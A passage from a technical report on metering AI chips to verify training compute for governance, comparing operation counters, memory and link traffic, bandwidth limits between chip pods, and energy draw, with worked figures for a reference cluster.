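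The engine also shows why the counter should follow the format of the arithmetic, not the format of the stored weights. Models can store their weights in 4-bit form, but the engine expands them to 16 bits before multiplying. Bryngelson found that these models ran about 2.4 times as fast as ones with 16-bit weights, mainly because they moved less data. A verifier who saw 4-bit weights and applied a 4-bit rate would overestimate the arithmetic.

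This is evidence that such counters are feasible, but not that they are accurate, because Bryngelson could read their names but not their values. Apple's software switches the counters off for third-party applications. When Bryngelson forced them on, the program failed to load because ordinary compiled programs lack the section the system needs to set up the readings. On the newer M5, the counters are behind another security boundary. A governance meter would need counters that the verifier can read and the chip's user cannot switch off.

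Counting only the Neural Engine would also fail the coverage rule. Apple's standard software splits a model between the CPU, the GPU and the engine without reporting to the application which part ran where. In tests of batched matrix multiplication, the engine was faster than the GPU only below a matrix size of 2,048. The GPU's throughput is therefore far more than 2% of the engine's, so a meter for the whole chip would have to include the GPU.

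### New formats and processing in memory

A new number format can leave operations uncounted even if the chip gains no new unit. On a GB200, peak 4-bit throughput is four times the 16-bit baseline, and an operation counter that ignored the 4-bit format could miss all of it. The designer should therefore apply the coverage rule to every combination of unit and format. Apple's list may already be out of date. Bryngelson found that the compiler has 8-bit floating-point operations, active only on the newest target, but found no counter with a matching name.

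New instructions or firmware could also add formats the meter's designers never listed. One safeguard is a catch-all register that counts cycles in which a unit executes an instruction the meter doesn't recognize. The verifier would convert these cycles at the chip's highest rate. Developers would then have a reason to want new formats classified, because unclassified formats would inflate their readings.

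Processing in memory would carry out some of the accelerator's computations inside the memory stack or close to it. Petrie and Aarne report that HBM currently has little or no programmable computing ability, but that major memory makers, including Samsung, are trying to add it. An H100 has five HBM stacks, so by the 2% rule they would need counters once each stack could perform about 4 TFLOP/s. Data processed inside a stack would never cross the interface to the main chip, so a counter at that interface would miss both the arithmetic and the traffic.

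Petrie and Aarne see processors inside high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a promising place to put verification logic, because they would have direct access to the workload and could spot-check the main chip's calculations. But the companies that make HBM generally don't design the accelerators. Metering arithmetic done in memory would therefore require a second manufacturer to build counters into its product, and the verifier would have to trust readings from both.

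## Metering memory traffic and occupancy

Every number that the tensor cores multiply comes from memory, so a designer might meter memory traffic or occupancy instead of arithmetic. Traffic is the number of bytes that move between the HBM and the processor, and it accumulates over time, as operations do. Occupancy is the number of bytes that the memory holds at a given moment, and it can rise or fall.

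Monitoring tools use similar names for memory traffic and memory occupancy. In *memory metric reported by NVML and nvidia-smi seems to differ*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks why one tool shows 40% for a GPU's memory while another shows 6,715 of 7,982 MiB (84%) in use. The first figure was the share of time the GPU spent reading or writing memory, and the second was the share of memory set aside for programs.

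### Operations per byte

To estimate compute from traffic, a verifier needs to know how many operations the chip performs for each byte it moves. This ratio is the arithmetic intensity of the work:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved to or from memory

For a traffic meter, k in the formula "estimated compute = k × reading" is the arithmetic intensity. A single k can meet the EU's tolerance only if arithmetic intensity varies between jobs by a factor of less than about 1.9.

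The roofline model relates arithmetic intensity to speed. A chip cannot compute faster than its peak throughput, or faster than its memory can supply the data:

highest possible speed = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the maximum number of bytes per second that the memory can move. On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity (FLOP per byte moved), the maximum speed rises in a straight line and then becomes flat. The H100's memory bandwidth is about 3.35 TB/s, so its line becomes flat at 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Work is memory-bound below that point and compute-bound above it.

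The crossover from memory-bound to compute-bound work is at 139 FLOP per byte on the V100 and 156 on the A100. It has risen because memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than compute, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains. Work that is compute-bound on one GPU can therefore be memory-bound on a newer one, which *KernelSight-LM* (2026) describes as a difficulty in predicting performance across GPU generations.

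Matrix multiplication shows how widely arithmetic intensity can vary. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations. With 16-bit numbers, reading both matrices once and writing the result moves 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes. Suppose 8,192 tokens must pass through a layer with an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix. The chip can process them all at once, in batches of 128, or one at a time. The arithmetic intensities in the table match those in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* for matrices of these sizes.

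| Tokens per batch | Total operations | Total bytes moved | FLOP per byte | Shortest time on the reference chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 0.40 GB | 2,730 | 1.1 ms |
| 128 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8.9 GB | 124 | 2.6 ms |
| 1 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,100 GB | Just under 1 | 328 ms |

The arithmetic is identical in every row. The traffic differs because the chip reads the 134 MB of weights once in the first row, 64 times in the second and 8,192 times in the third.

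Training is closer to the upper rows because thousands of tokens go through each layer together, while text generation is closer to the last row because the model writes one token at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the forward pass in training at over 200 FLOP per byte. For generation, it gives the example of a model with 140 GB of weights. The chip must read all of them to perform 140 billion operations, which is 1 FLOP per byte. Prefill, the stage that processes a customer's prompt, is more like training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) places it near or above the crossover.

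A chip with memory traffic of 2 TB/s could be training at 400 TFLOP/s or generating text at 2 TFLOP/s. Because compute rates can differ 200-fold at the same traffic, traffic is a better guide to the kind of work than to its amount.

### Batching, caching and fusion

Even for one kind of work, memory traffic depends heavily on the software. Companies that serve models to customers usually generate many answers at once, so the chip uses each weight it reads for all of them. But each answer has its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the tokens so far, which the chip has to read again for every new token. *RooflineBench* (2026) therefore approximates the traffic for each generated token as the weights plus the KV cache.

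The reference model has 800 GB of weights in 16-bit form. If the average KV cache is 4 GB, generating a single answer takes about 1 FLOP per byte read from memory. With 100 answers in progress, the ratio rises to 67 because they share each read of the weights. Each answer still needs its own cache, so the ratio cannot exceed about 200 however many answers are in progress (ignoring the arithmetic of attention itself).

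On-chip caches also reduce traffic. Computing each tile of a large matrix product requires the matching rows and columns of the inputs. With tiles of 256 by 128 numbers, the 8,192-token multiplication in the table has 2,048 tiles, which together load 12.9 GB of inputs. If all of that came from HBM, the traffic would be 32 times the 0.40 GB in the table. But the A100 has a 40 MB cache between its memory and its multiprocessors, and data already in the cache is not read from HBM again. The actual traffic is between 0.40 GB and 12.9 GB, depending on the size of the cache and the order of the tiles.

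Other steps in training do little arithmetic per byte they move. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives under 10 FLOP per byte for layer normalization, which rescales a layer's output, and 0.25 for ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Developers reduce memory traffic by kernel fusion, which combines several steps into one kernel so intermediate results stay on the chip.

Fusion reduces memory traffic especially sharply in attention. For 8,192 tokens and 128 numbers per token, the inputs and output of one attention unit take up 8.4 MB in 16-bit numbers, while the scores relating every token to every other take up 134 MB. Unfused software writes and reads these scores twice, before and after normalizing them, so it moves about 545 MB in total. Fused software that reads each input once moves only 8.4 MB, a 65-fold reduction for the same model FLOP. For this reason, *Set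 Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) counts no memory traffic for the normalizing step in its performance model.

A mixture of experts has the opposite effect, because the tokens are spread over more weights. Tao and colleagues compare a layer of 64 experts, of which each token uses four, with a dense layer that does the same arithmetic. Their formulas imply that the mixture moves four times as many bytes for 16,384 tokens and nearly 13 times as many for 1,024. The calculations cover only the forward pass and assume that the tokens are spread evenly and that nothing stays in the cache between multiplications.

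A traffic meter would do badly in an adversarial test. Larger batches, better caching and fusion all lower its reading, and developers already want them because they make training faster.

### What memory counters report

A designer who still wants to measure traffic cannot simply add up the readings in today's monitoring software. NVIDIA reports memory activity only as a share of cycles, which reaches about 80% at most in practice. Converting the share into bytes requires the memory's bandwidth:

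bytes = share of cycles × bandwidth × time

On the reference chip, a reading of 40% would mean about 1.3 TB/s, provided every active cycle carried a full load of data.

The memory figure in NVIDIA's management library is cruder. It gives the percentage of time in which the memory was being read or written at all, so frequent small reads could in principle produce a high percentage while moving few bytes.

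NVIDIA's developer profiler has counters for bytes read and bytes written, according to a reply in the forum thread *Profiling device memory bandwidth utilization*. A purpose-built meter should use similar counters. A 64-bit register counting single bytes would overflow after 64 days at full bandwidth, so the meter should count in larger units, such as 64-byte blocks.

### Bytes held in memory

Occupancy depends mainly on the size of the model and how the developer trains it. In mixed-precision training, most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, but the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates. The Adam optimizer, a common method of adjusting the weights, also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Each parameter then needs 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for the two averages, or 16 bytes in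 total.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter reference model needs 6.4 TB, which fits in 80 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Other training methods need more or less:

| Training method | Bytes per parameter | Reference model | Chips of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 16-bit gradients | 16 | 6.4 TB | 80 |
| Adam, 32-bit gradients | 18 | 7.2 TB | 90 |
| Adam, 32-bit gradients, 16-bit averages | 14 | 5.6 TB | 70 |
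| Adam, 16-bit gradients, 8-bit averages | 10 | 4.0 TB | 50 |

Tao and colleagues use 32-bit gradients in their own software, and report that the developers of DeepSeek-V3 stored Adam's averages in 16 bits. They also use Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average instead of two, so it needs 14 bytes per parameter with 32-bit gradients. The 8-bit row leaves out the small scaling factors that 8-bit optimizers store alongside the averages.

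The reference cluster has 1.6 PB of memory, enough for 256 copies of the 6.4 TB. Total occupancy therefore bounds the model's size only loosely. If the memory were full, a verifier who assumed 16 bytes per parameter could conclude only that the model had at most about 100 trillion parameters.

The same model can also take up very different amounts of memory, because clusters usually train several copies of it at once on different data. Sharding divides some or all of the training state among the chips so that they don't each hold a duplicate. Tao and colleagues describe a scheme in which each copy keeps its own 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradients, at 6 bytes per parameter, and the other 12 bytes are divided among the copies. If the reference cluster used this scheme to train 256 copies on 80 chips each, the copies would take up about 620 TB in total. Sharding everything across the whole cluster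 would need only 7.2 TB, not counting activations and temporary working space.

Measurements confirm that memory occupancy can change while the amount of work stays nearly the same. Tao and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs, first with every expert on every GPU and then with the experts divided among the GPUs. Peak memory use fell from 129 GiB to 78 GiB, but tokens processed per second changed by only 1%. In another test, recomputing activations reduced peak memory by about a quarter, even though the chips did more arithmetic.

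Software also reserves memory it isn't using. Training frameworks often keep freed memory so they can reuse it quickly, and software for serving models may claim most of a chip's memory at the start to make room for KV caches. The usual occupancy reading measures allocation, so it includes all of this memory as used.

A developer could make the reading misleading by allocating empty space, or by moving the optimizer's data to the host computer's memory between updates. Moving activations would be harder. In one case Tao and colleagues analysed, the GPU produced them about six times as fast as the link to the host could carry them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes timed challenges that could show whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

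Even a perfect estimate of the model's size would not reveal its training compute. Training the reference model on one trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Training it on 26 trillion would take six times the threshold, yet both runs would hold the same amount of training state in memory. Customers may also object to a reading that helps outsiders infer their model's size.

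### Chips that keep weights in SRAM

Some accelerators store their data in SRAM, a fast kind of memory built into the processor. Groq's LPU, a chip for running trained models, has no HBM, so a meter at the HBM interface would record no traffic. The LPU can read its SRAM at about 150 TB/s, 45 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Generation that performs 1 FLOP per byte read could therefore reach about 150 TFLOP/s before memory bandwidth limited it, compared with 3.35 TFLOP/s on an H100.

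SRAM takes up much more space per byte than HBM, which limits how much of it a chip can hold. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. The reference model's 6.4 TB would fill about 145 of these processors. For large models, Cerebras instead keeps the weights in separate memory units and streams them to the wafer over a link, so a meter would have to count them as link traffic.

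A verifier would have to account for SRAM-based chips even if they were designed for inference, because a developer could use them to generate synthetic data or rollouts for reinforcement learning, which can count toward a model's training compute. Counting SRAM traffic instead would not give comparable readings across chips, since they differ in how often they reuse a number before fetching it again. An operation counter would still work, because the chip has to do the arithmetic no matter where the weights are stored.

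### What memory adds to an operation count

Memory readings are poor evidence of how much arithmetic a chip has done. In an experiment on V100s, covered in the section on energy, adding memory activity did not improve a linear estimate. But if a meter also counts operations, dividing that count by the memory traffic gives the arithmetic intensity of the work. Both readings would have to cover the same period, which some hardware already allows. For example, monitoring software on the T4, an older NVIDIA GPU, can collect tensor-core and memory activity at the same time.

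Arithmetic intensity could help distinguish recomputation from generation in reinforcement learning, which is impossible with an operation counter alone. Recomputation processes many tokens together, as the original forward pass did, while generation usually has a much lower arithmetic intensity. If a developer attributed a quarter of the operations to recomputation, but the chips had spent weeks at 67 FLOP per byte, the verifier would have good reason to ask for more evidence. The meter would need separate readings for different periods, because a single total would combine the two kinds of work.

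Inference can be hard to distinguish from training. Prefill and reward-model scoring of finished answers both process many tokens at once, so they can look like the forward pass in training. Generation with very large batches and short answers can also come close to training's arithmetic intensity.

Disguising training as generation would slow the training down, however. A developer could lower the apparent arithmetic intensity by making the chip read data it doesn't need, but only until the chip uses all its memory bandwidth. A reference chip executing 445 TFLOP/s reaches that limit at 133 FLOP per byte. To get down to 67, the developer would have to halve the chip's rate of arithmetic, which would double the length of the run. To reach the 1 FLOP per byte typical of generating one answer at a time, the developer would have to slow the chip's arithmetic by a factor of about 133.

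Metering occupancy adds less information than metering traffic. A developer with plenty of unallocated memory has little reason to recompute activations, so a low occupancy reading would make a claim of heavy recomputation less plausible. But software can raise the reading with almost no slowdown by allocating memory it never uses. If the meter has room for only one memory counter, it should count the bytes moved.

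## Metering bytes sent between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which exchange data throughout the run. A link counter adds up the bytes that each chip sends and receives. This total grows as training proceeds, so a verifier could try to estimate compute from it, but the conversion depends on how the developer has divided the work.

### Dividing a model among chips

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways to divide training, which developers usually combine:

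- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and its own share of the batch. The replicas average their gradients once per step.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer among several chips, which then have to combine their partial results.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips. Each stage passes activations forward to the next stage and later receives gradients back from it.
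- Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.

NVLink moves hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server, while the network between servers moves tens. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server and run pipeline and data parallelism between servers. Meta used all three to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Different hardware can change this arrangement. DeepSeek's chips had reduced NVLink bandwidth, so it trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism and spread the experts 64 ways instead. Ding and colleagues describe Google's TPU v6e as joining 256 chips in one grid of fast links, which makes the server boundary matter much less.

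### Gradient traffic in data parallelism

Suppose the reference cluster holds 160 replicas of the model, each split across 128 chips, and trains on 16 million tokens per batch. Each chip holds 1/128 of the model, or about 3.1 billion parameters, and produces 6.25 GB of 16-bit gradients per step. The 160 chips that hold the same part of the model, one in each replica, have to average their gradients.

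The standard method is a ring all-reduce. The 160 chips form a ring and cut their gradients into 160 parts. Each chip sends one part to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After 159 rounds, every chip holds one part that includes the gradients of all 160 replicas. The finished parts then travel around the ring for another 159 rounds until every chip has all of them. Each chip has sent almost twice the size of its gradients:

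bytes sent per chip per step = 2 × (R − 1)/R × 2P/m ≈ 4P/m

R is the number of replicas, P the number of parameters and m the number of chips per replica. On the reference cluster, this gives about 12.5 GB. In the same step, the cluster performs 6 × P × B model FLOP, where B is the number of tokens per batch, and each chip does its share of that:

bytes per FLOP = (4P/m) ÷ (6PB/(R × m)) = 2R/(3B)

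The size of the model cancels out of the ratio of bytes sent to FLOP performed. The reference cluster sends 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ bytes per FLOP, so a chip that performs its share of the 6.3 × 10²⁵ model FLOP sends about 20.5 PB over the 90 days.

A verifier can't use one conversion factor for models of every size, because the factor depends on the number of replicas and the batch size. Rearranged, the formula gives 1.5 FLOP per byte for each token that a replica processes in a step. Each replica in the reference run processes 100,000 tokens per step, so the verifier's conversion factor, k, would be 150,000 FLOP per byte. If the developer doubles the batch to 32 million tokens, the run needs half as many steps, and each chip sends half as much data, about 10 PB, for the same compute. Spreading each replica over 256 chips without changing the batch also halves the traffic. Batches can't grow indefinitely,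 because beyond a certain size, enlarging them doesn't improve training enough to justify the extra tokens.

Other software choices increase the number of bytes sent. Gradients in 32-bit form take twice as many bytes as in 16-bit form. For each microbatch (a piece of the batch small enough to process at once), the sharded software that Tao and colleagues replaced gathered weights from other chips and then discarded them. If the reference cluster did this twice for each of eight microbatches, each chip would send about 106 GB per step instead of 12.5 GB.

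### Traffic from the other forms of parallelism

To compare the other forms, suppose the reference model has 128 layers and a width of 16,384 numbers per token, the same width as Llama 3.1 405B. Each replica has 16 pipeline stages, and the eight chips in each stage split every layer in that stage through tensor parallelism.

| Form of parallelism | What a chip sends | When | Usual link | Reference chip, per step |
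|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients of the weights | Once per step | Network between servers | 12.5 GB |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer, for every token | NVLink | About 180 GB |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | At each stage boundary, for every token | Network between servers | About 0.8 GB |
| Expert | Token vectors and expert outputs | In every mixture-of-experts layer | Either | None, as the model is dense |

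*The pipeline figure assumes that the eight chips in a stage divide the sending between them.*

A meter that added up all these bytes would mostly measure traffic from tensor parallelism. That traffic depends on the model's width and on how many chips share a layer, but not on the batch size, and it disappears if the developer chooses a layout like DeepSeek's. Developers change layouts to speed up training, and the effects on traffic are unpredictable. Ding and colleagues found that layouts that overlap more of the communication with computation can also send more data and take longer per step.

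Performing reductions inside switches also changes how many bytes the chips send, though the model FLOP stay the same. In a ring, the chips do the adding, so each gradient value leaves a chip about twice. A switch that can add numbers collects the gradients from every chip, sums them and sends back the result, so each chip sends its gradients only once. This would cut the reference chip's gradient traffic from 12.5 GB to 6.25 GB per step. For tensor parallelism among eight chips, the ring sends each partial result 1.75 times, so a switch would cut 180 GB to about 105 GB.

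Either doubling the batch or turning on in-switch reduction is enough to put a fixed k outside the EU's tolerance. Adding link traffic also did not improve a linear estimate of compute in the V100 experiment described in the energy section.

### Training with little communication

Some developers have reduced gradient traffic far more than this so they can train across sites with slow connections. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each worker (a replica or a group of replicas) trains its own copy of the model for many steps without exchanging anything with the others. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The workers average these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average as a gradient to update the shared model. Every worker continues from the updated model. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step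 cuts the traffic between workers by a factor of 100, before any compression.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest training run of this kind over the internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, trained a 72-billion-parameter model and exchanged updates every 30 steps. The software sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It saved what it left out and added that to later updates.

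| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Model FLOP (6 × P × D) | Updates between workers | Update size per step, relative to 16-bit gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 8-bit, every 100 steps | 1/200 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10²² | 16-bit, every 24 steps | 1/24 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 in 64 values, every 30 steps | 1/2,200 |

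Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression. They compare the updates with 32-bit values and don't count the saving from exchanging them only every 30 steps. The last column of the table includes this saving and uses 16-bit gradients as the baseline.

Each round of the Covenant run had 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after conventional training on nearly twice as many tokens. The two models learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Other comparisons have similar problems. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) notes that the Photon system reportedly beat its centralized baseline, but took about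 eight times as many optimizer steps on the same number of tokens.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) made the exchange asynchronous, so that workers never wait for one another. They calculated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time when a 5-billion-parameter model trains at eight sites with one-second steps. Ordinary data parallelism needs 198 Gbit/s, while their method needs 3.3 Gbit/s with 16-bit updates or 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates, the chips send 24 times less data but need 60 times less bandwidth, because they can send the data while they compute. A byte counter would show only the 24-fold reduction. The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States at about the same speed as in a single data centre.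 Ordinary data parallelism was more than ten times slower over the same connections, though they had not reserved any extra bandwidth for it.

Compressing updates too much harms training. In a test with a small model, Douillard and colleagues found that 4-bit updates raised the model's error by 0.09%, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B's training run could use 2-bit values because it sent only the largest ones and carried the remainder forward to later updates.

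Low-communication methods reduce traffic between workers but not within them. If the reference cluster ran as eight workers of 20 replicas each, the replicas in each worker would still average their gradients at every step, and each chip's link counter would read almost the same as before. A developer who wanted a low reading would have to make every replica a separate worker. With Covenant's settings, each chip would then send an average of about 2.8 MB of updates per step instead of 12.5 GB, roughly 4,400 times less. But every Covenant worker downloads all the others' updates, so with 160 workers each chip would receive about 450 MB per step, only 28 times less than before. A meter should therefore count bytes received as well as bytes sent.

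Nobody has shown publicly that 160 workers would produce a good model at this scale. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU threshold, and Douillard and colleagues got slightly worse results with 16 workers than with eight in small tests. They also report that their method improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, up to the 9 billion parameters they tried.

Low-communication methods now extend beyond data parallelism. Avraham and colleagues spread the pipeline stages of an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections. They compressed the traffic between stages about 100-fold and reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster. *PowerScale* (2026) reports that industry systems such as Microsoft's "AI superfactory" also split the model across sites. Other methods drop the exchange among all workers. *Factored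 Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with approximate mixing, and *SPICE* (2026) has each worker send a few values to many peers. No single formula would convert traffic from all these systems into compute.

Link traffic is therefore a poor measure of compute when someone is trying to hide the size of a training run. The Covenant run sent updates thousands of times smaller than ordinary gradients and spent less than 6% of its time on communication.

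### Showing which chips work together

Link counters are still useful because they show which chips exchange data. The other candidate meters record only activity inside one chip, so their readings cannot show whether the reference cluster trained one large model or ten small ones.

For example, suppose a developer claims to have trained two unrelated models, one on each half of the cluster. Those models would exchange no gradients. If the whole cluster was instead training one model, each of the 128 gradient rings would have to cross between the halves at least once in each direction, so at least 1.6 TB would cross each way in every step.

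Low-communication training weakens this evidence but doesn't remove it. With INTELLECT-1's settings, the average would fall to about 8 GB per step, which is still far more than the 17 MB of training text for half the batch, at 17 bits per token. Other traffic could hide the updates better than training text could. For instance, the developer might have an honest reason to move a saved copy of the reference model's full training state, which is 6.4 TB, between the halves. A high reading therefore needs an explanation, while a very low one is strong evidence that two groups of chips did not train a model together by any published method.

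Metering links could also help identify chips used for reinforcement learning. Chips that generate rollouts need the model's latest weights regularly, whereas chips that serve a finished model to customers can keep the same weights for weeks. Repeated 800 GB transfers from a training group would suggest that the receiving chips are part of the same run.

A total byte count for each chip doesn't show where the bytes went, so the verifier also needs a map of the cabling or separate counts at the boundaries between groups. The GPU's PCIe counter is a poor measure of traffic between servers because it includes data that only goes to the host computer. For example, the Covenant software moved optimizer data out of GPU memory and back again in every round, which could add many bytes to that counter without any data leaving the server.

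The network card is a better place for the meter. Petrie and Aarne consider it a promising location for a guarantee processor because it sits on the data path and a third party might be able to modify it without the chip maker's help. A meter there would miss traffic that stays on NVLink, which joins 72 GPUs in some newer systems. A detailed record would also reveal the timing of training steps, which the section on time resolution discusses.

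### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose restricting links as well as observing them. Their plan, which builds on an earlier idea of manufacturing chips in fixed sets, divides a data centre into pods of 128 chips. Links inside a pod run at full speed, but each pod can exchange data with the outside at only 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s). Inspectors and security cameras would check the networking equipment, so the verifier would not need to see any code.

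The plan relies on text being much smaller than gradients. Using published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod serving the model to customers needs at most 85 KB/s for tokens. A pod taking part in ordinary data-parallel training would have to send 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s, which is 1.5 million times as much.

They expected low-communication training to narrow the gap. In 2024 they assumed that developers could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce the required bandwidth to about 13 MB/s. They set the limit roughly 100 times lower still, so that even this kind of training would be impractically slow.

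The Covenant run tests that assumption in practice. Its 2,200-fold reduction would cut the same 131 GB/s to about 60 MB/s, so training at the proposed limit would be almost 500 times slower. The slowdown would be smaller if workers exchanged updates less often. Early DiLoCo experiments on a very small model worked with 500 steps between exchanges. Combined with Covenant's compression, that would require about 3.6 MB/s, and the limit would slow training by a factor of only 29. Nobody has shown that the combination works for a large model, but the limit would need regular review in case it does.

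Scher and Thiergart also considered pipeline parallelism between pods. If 128 pods each ran one stage of a very deep model, the limit would allow training on 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the data sent between pods were compressed 100-fold. Avraham and colleagues have since achieved about that much compression in a real run. But 1,250 tokens per second is still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

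The exceptions are a greater weakness. Loading that model through a 1 Mb/s connection would take 75 days, so the plan allows full bandwidth at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could wait for those periods to exchange updates. At 6.2 seconds per step, the workers would train separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the early experiments, and the model would probably perform worse. Allowing full speed only for incoming data would prevent most of this, since loading a model doesn't require sending anything out.

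If the limit holds, it caps the size of a training run. A pod of 128 reference chips running for a year at its 8-bit peak could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold. However, Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limit would not stop pods from generating synthetic data, because the output is only text. If data generation came to dominate training compute, developers could do most of the computation within the limit.

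Link counters offer a less restrictive version of the same plan. At 125 KB/s, a pod can send 10.8 GB a day. A verifier could let pods use faster links but ask for an explanation whenever a day's count exceeded that amount. This would be easier on operators who move images, video or saved models, but a counter reveals the excess only after the data has left the pod.

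## Metering energy

Every operation a chip performs uses electricity, so a developer cannot compute without raising the reading on an energy meter. Energy is also easy to measure from outside the chip. A meter on the power supply does not rely on the chip's own counters or firmware, and inspectors could fit one to a data centre that is already running.

If each chip in the reference cluster draws 700 W, the H100's rated maximum, for the full 90 days, the cluster uses about 31 GWh, or 1.1 × 10¹⁴ joules. It executes 7.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so each operation uses an average of 1.6 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). A verifier who knew this average could divide the total energy by it to get the correct number of operations. But the average applies only to this run, and another run may use a very different amount of energy per operation.

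### From joules to operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, use a simple model of a chip's power:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that the chip draws whether or not it is computing, such as current that leaks through idle transistors. Adding up both sides over time and rearranging gives the estimate a verifier wants:

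operations = (total energy − overhead energy) ÷ energy per operation

If 80 W of the reference chip's 700 W is overhead, the other 620 W powers 445 trillion operations per second, at 1.4 pJ each. Including overhead, the average is 1.6 pJ. If the chip worked at half the speed, the average would rise to about 1.8 pJ, even though each operation still used 1.4 pJ. The verifier therefore needs to know the overhead as well as the energy per operation.

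An operation count derived from energy use covers all executed operations, including padding and recomputation, since these use energy too. Converting it into model FLOP requires the same information about the software as converting a tensor-core reading.

### What an operation costs

Chips use energy mainly when their transistors switch on or off. The energy an operation uses depends on how many transistors switch and on the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues attribute the variation in energy per operation to four causes. They tested three by running the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location.

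| Cause | Range covered | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5 |
| Data values | All zeros to patterns in which every bit keeps flipping | 1.88 |
| Data location | On-chip cache or HBM | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Not tested, estimated from the physics | About 1.5 |

Average energy per operation ranged from 0.79 pJ for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers with alternating bits. These averages include overhead, which accounts for some of the difference between formats. An A100's 32-bit peak outside the tensor cores is only 19.5 trillion operations per second, so at that speed 80 W of overhead adds about 4 pJ to each operation.

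With 16-bit numbers alone, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, a factor of two. That is slightly more than the EU's tolerance allows for a single conversion factor, so metering energy narrowly fails even when the verifier knows the number format. If these A100 figures applied to the reference cluster, its 1.1 × 10¹⁴ joules could correspond to anything from 5.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Real training jobs probably vary less, because the low end comes from multiplying zeros. Random data, which resembles real training data more closely, used nearly as much energy as the most energy-intensive patterns.

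#### Number format

Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry, so it tends to draw less power. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) ran small tensor-core tests on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU and measured about 46 W with 8-bit numbers and 17 W with 4-bit numbers.

Software can also change the number format without changing the result. A GB200 can calculate a 32-bit matrix product by combining several 16-bit products on its tensor cores. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found this about 40% more energy-efficient than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for large matrices. This method would raise the operation count but lower the energy reading.

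#### Data values

A chip's energy use depends partly on the data values it processes, because a circuit uses more energy when its input bits change. An A100 has 3,456 units for 64-bit multiply-adds, each with 192 input bits that can flip from one cycle to the next. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposed that these flips are why processing random numbers draws more power.

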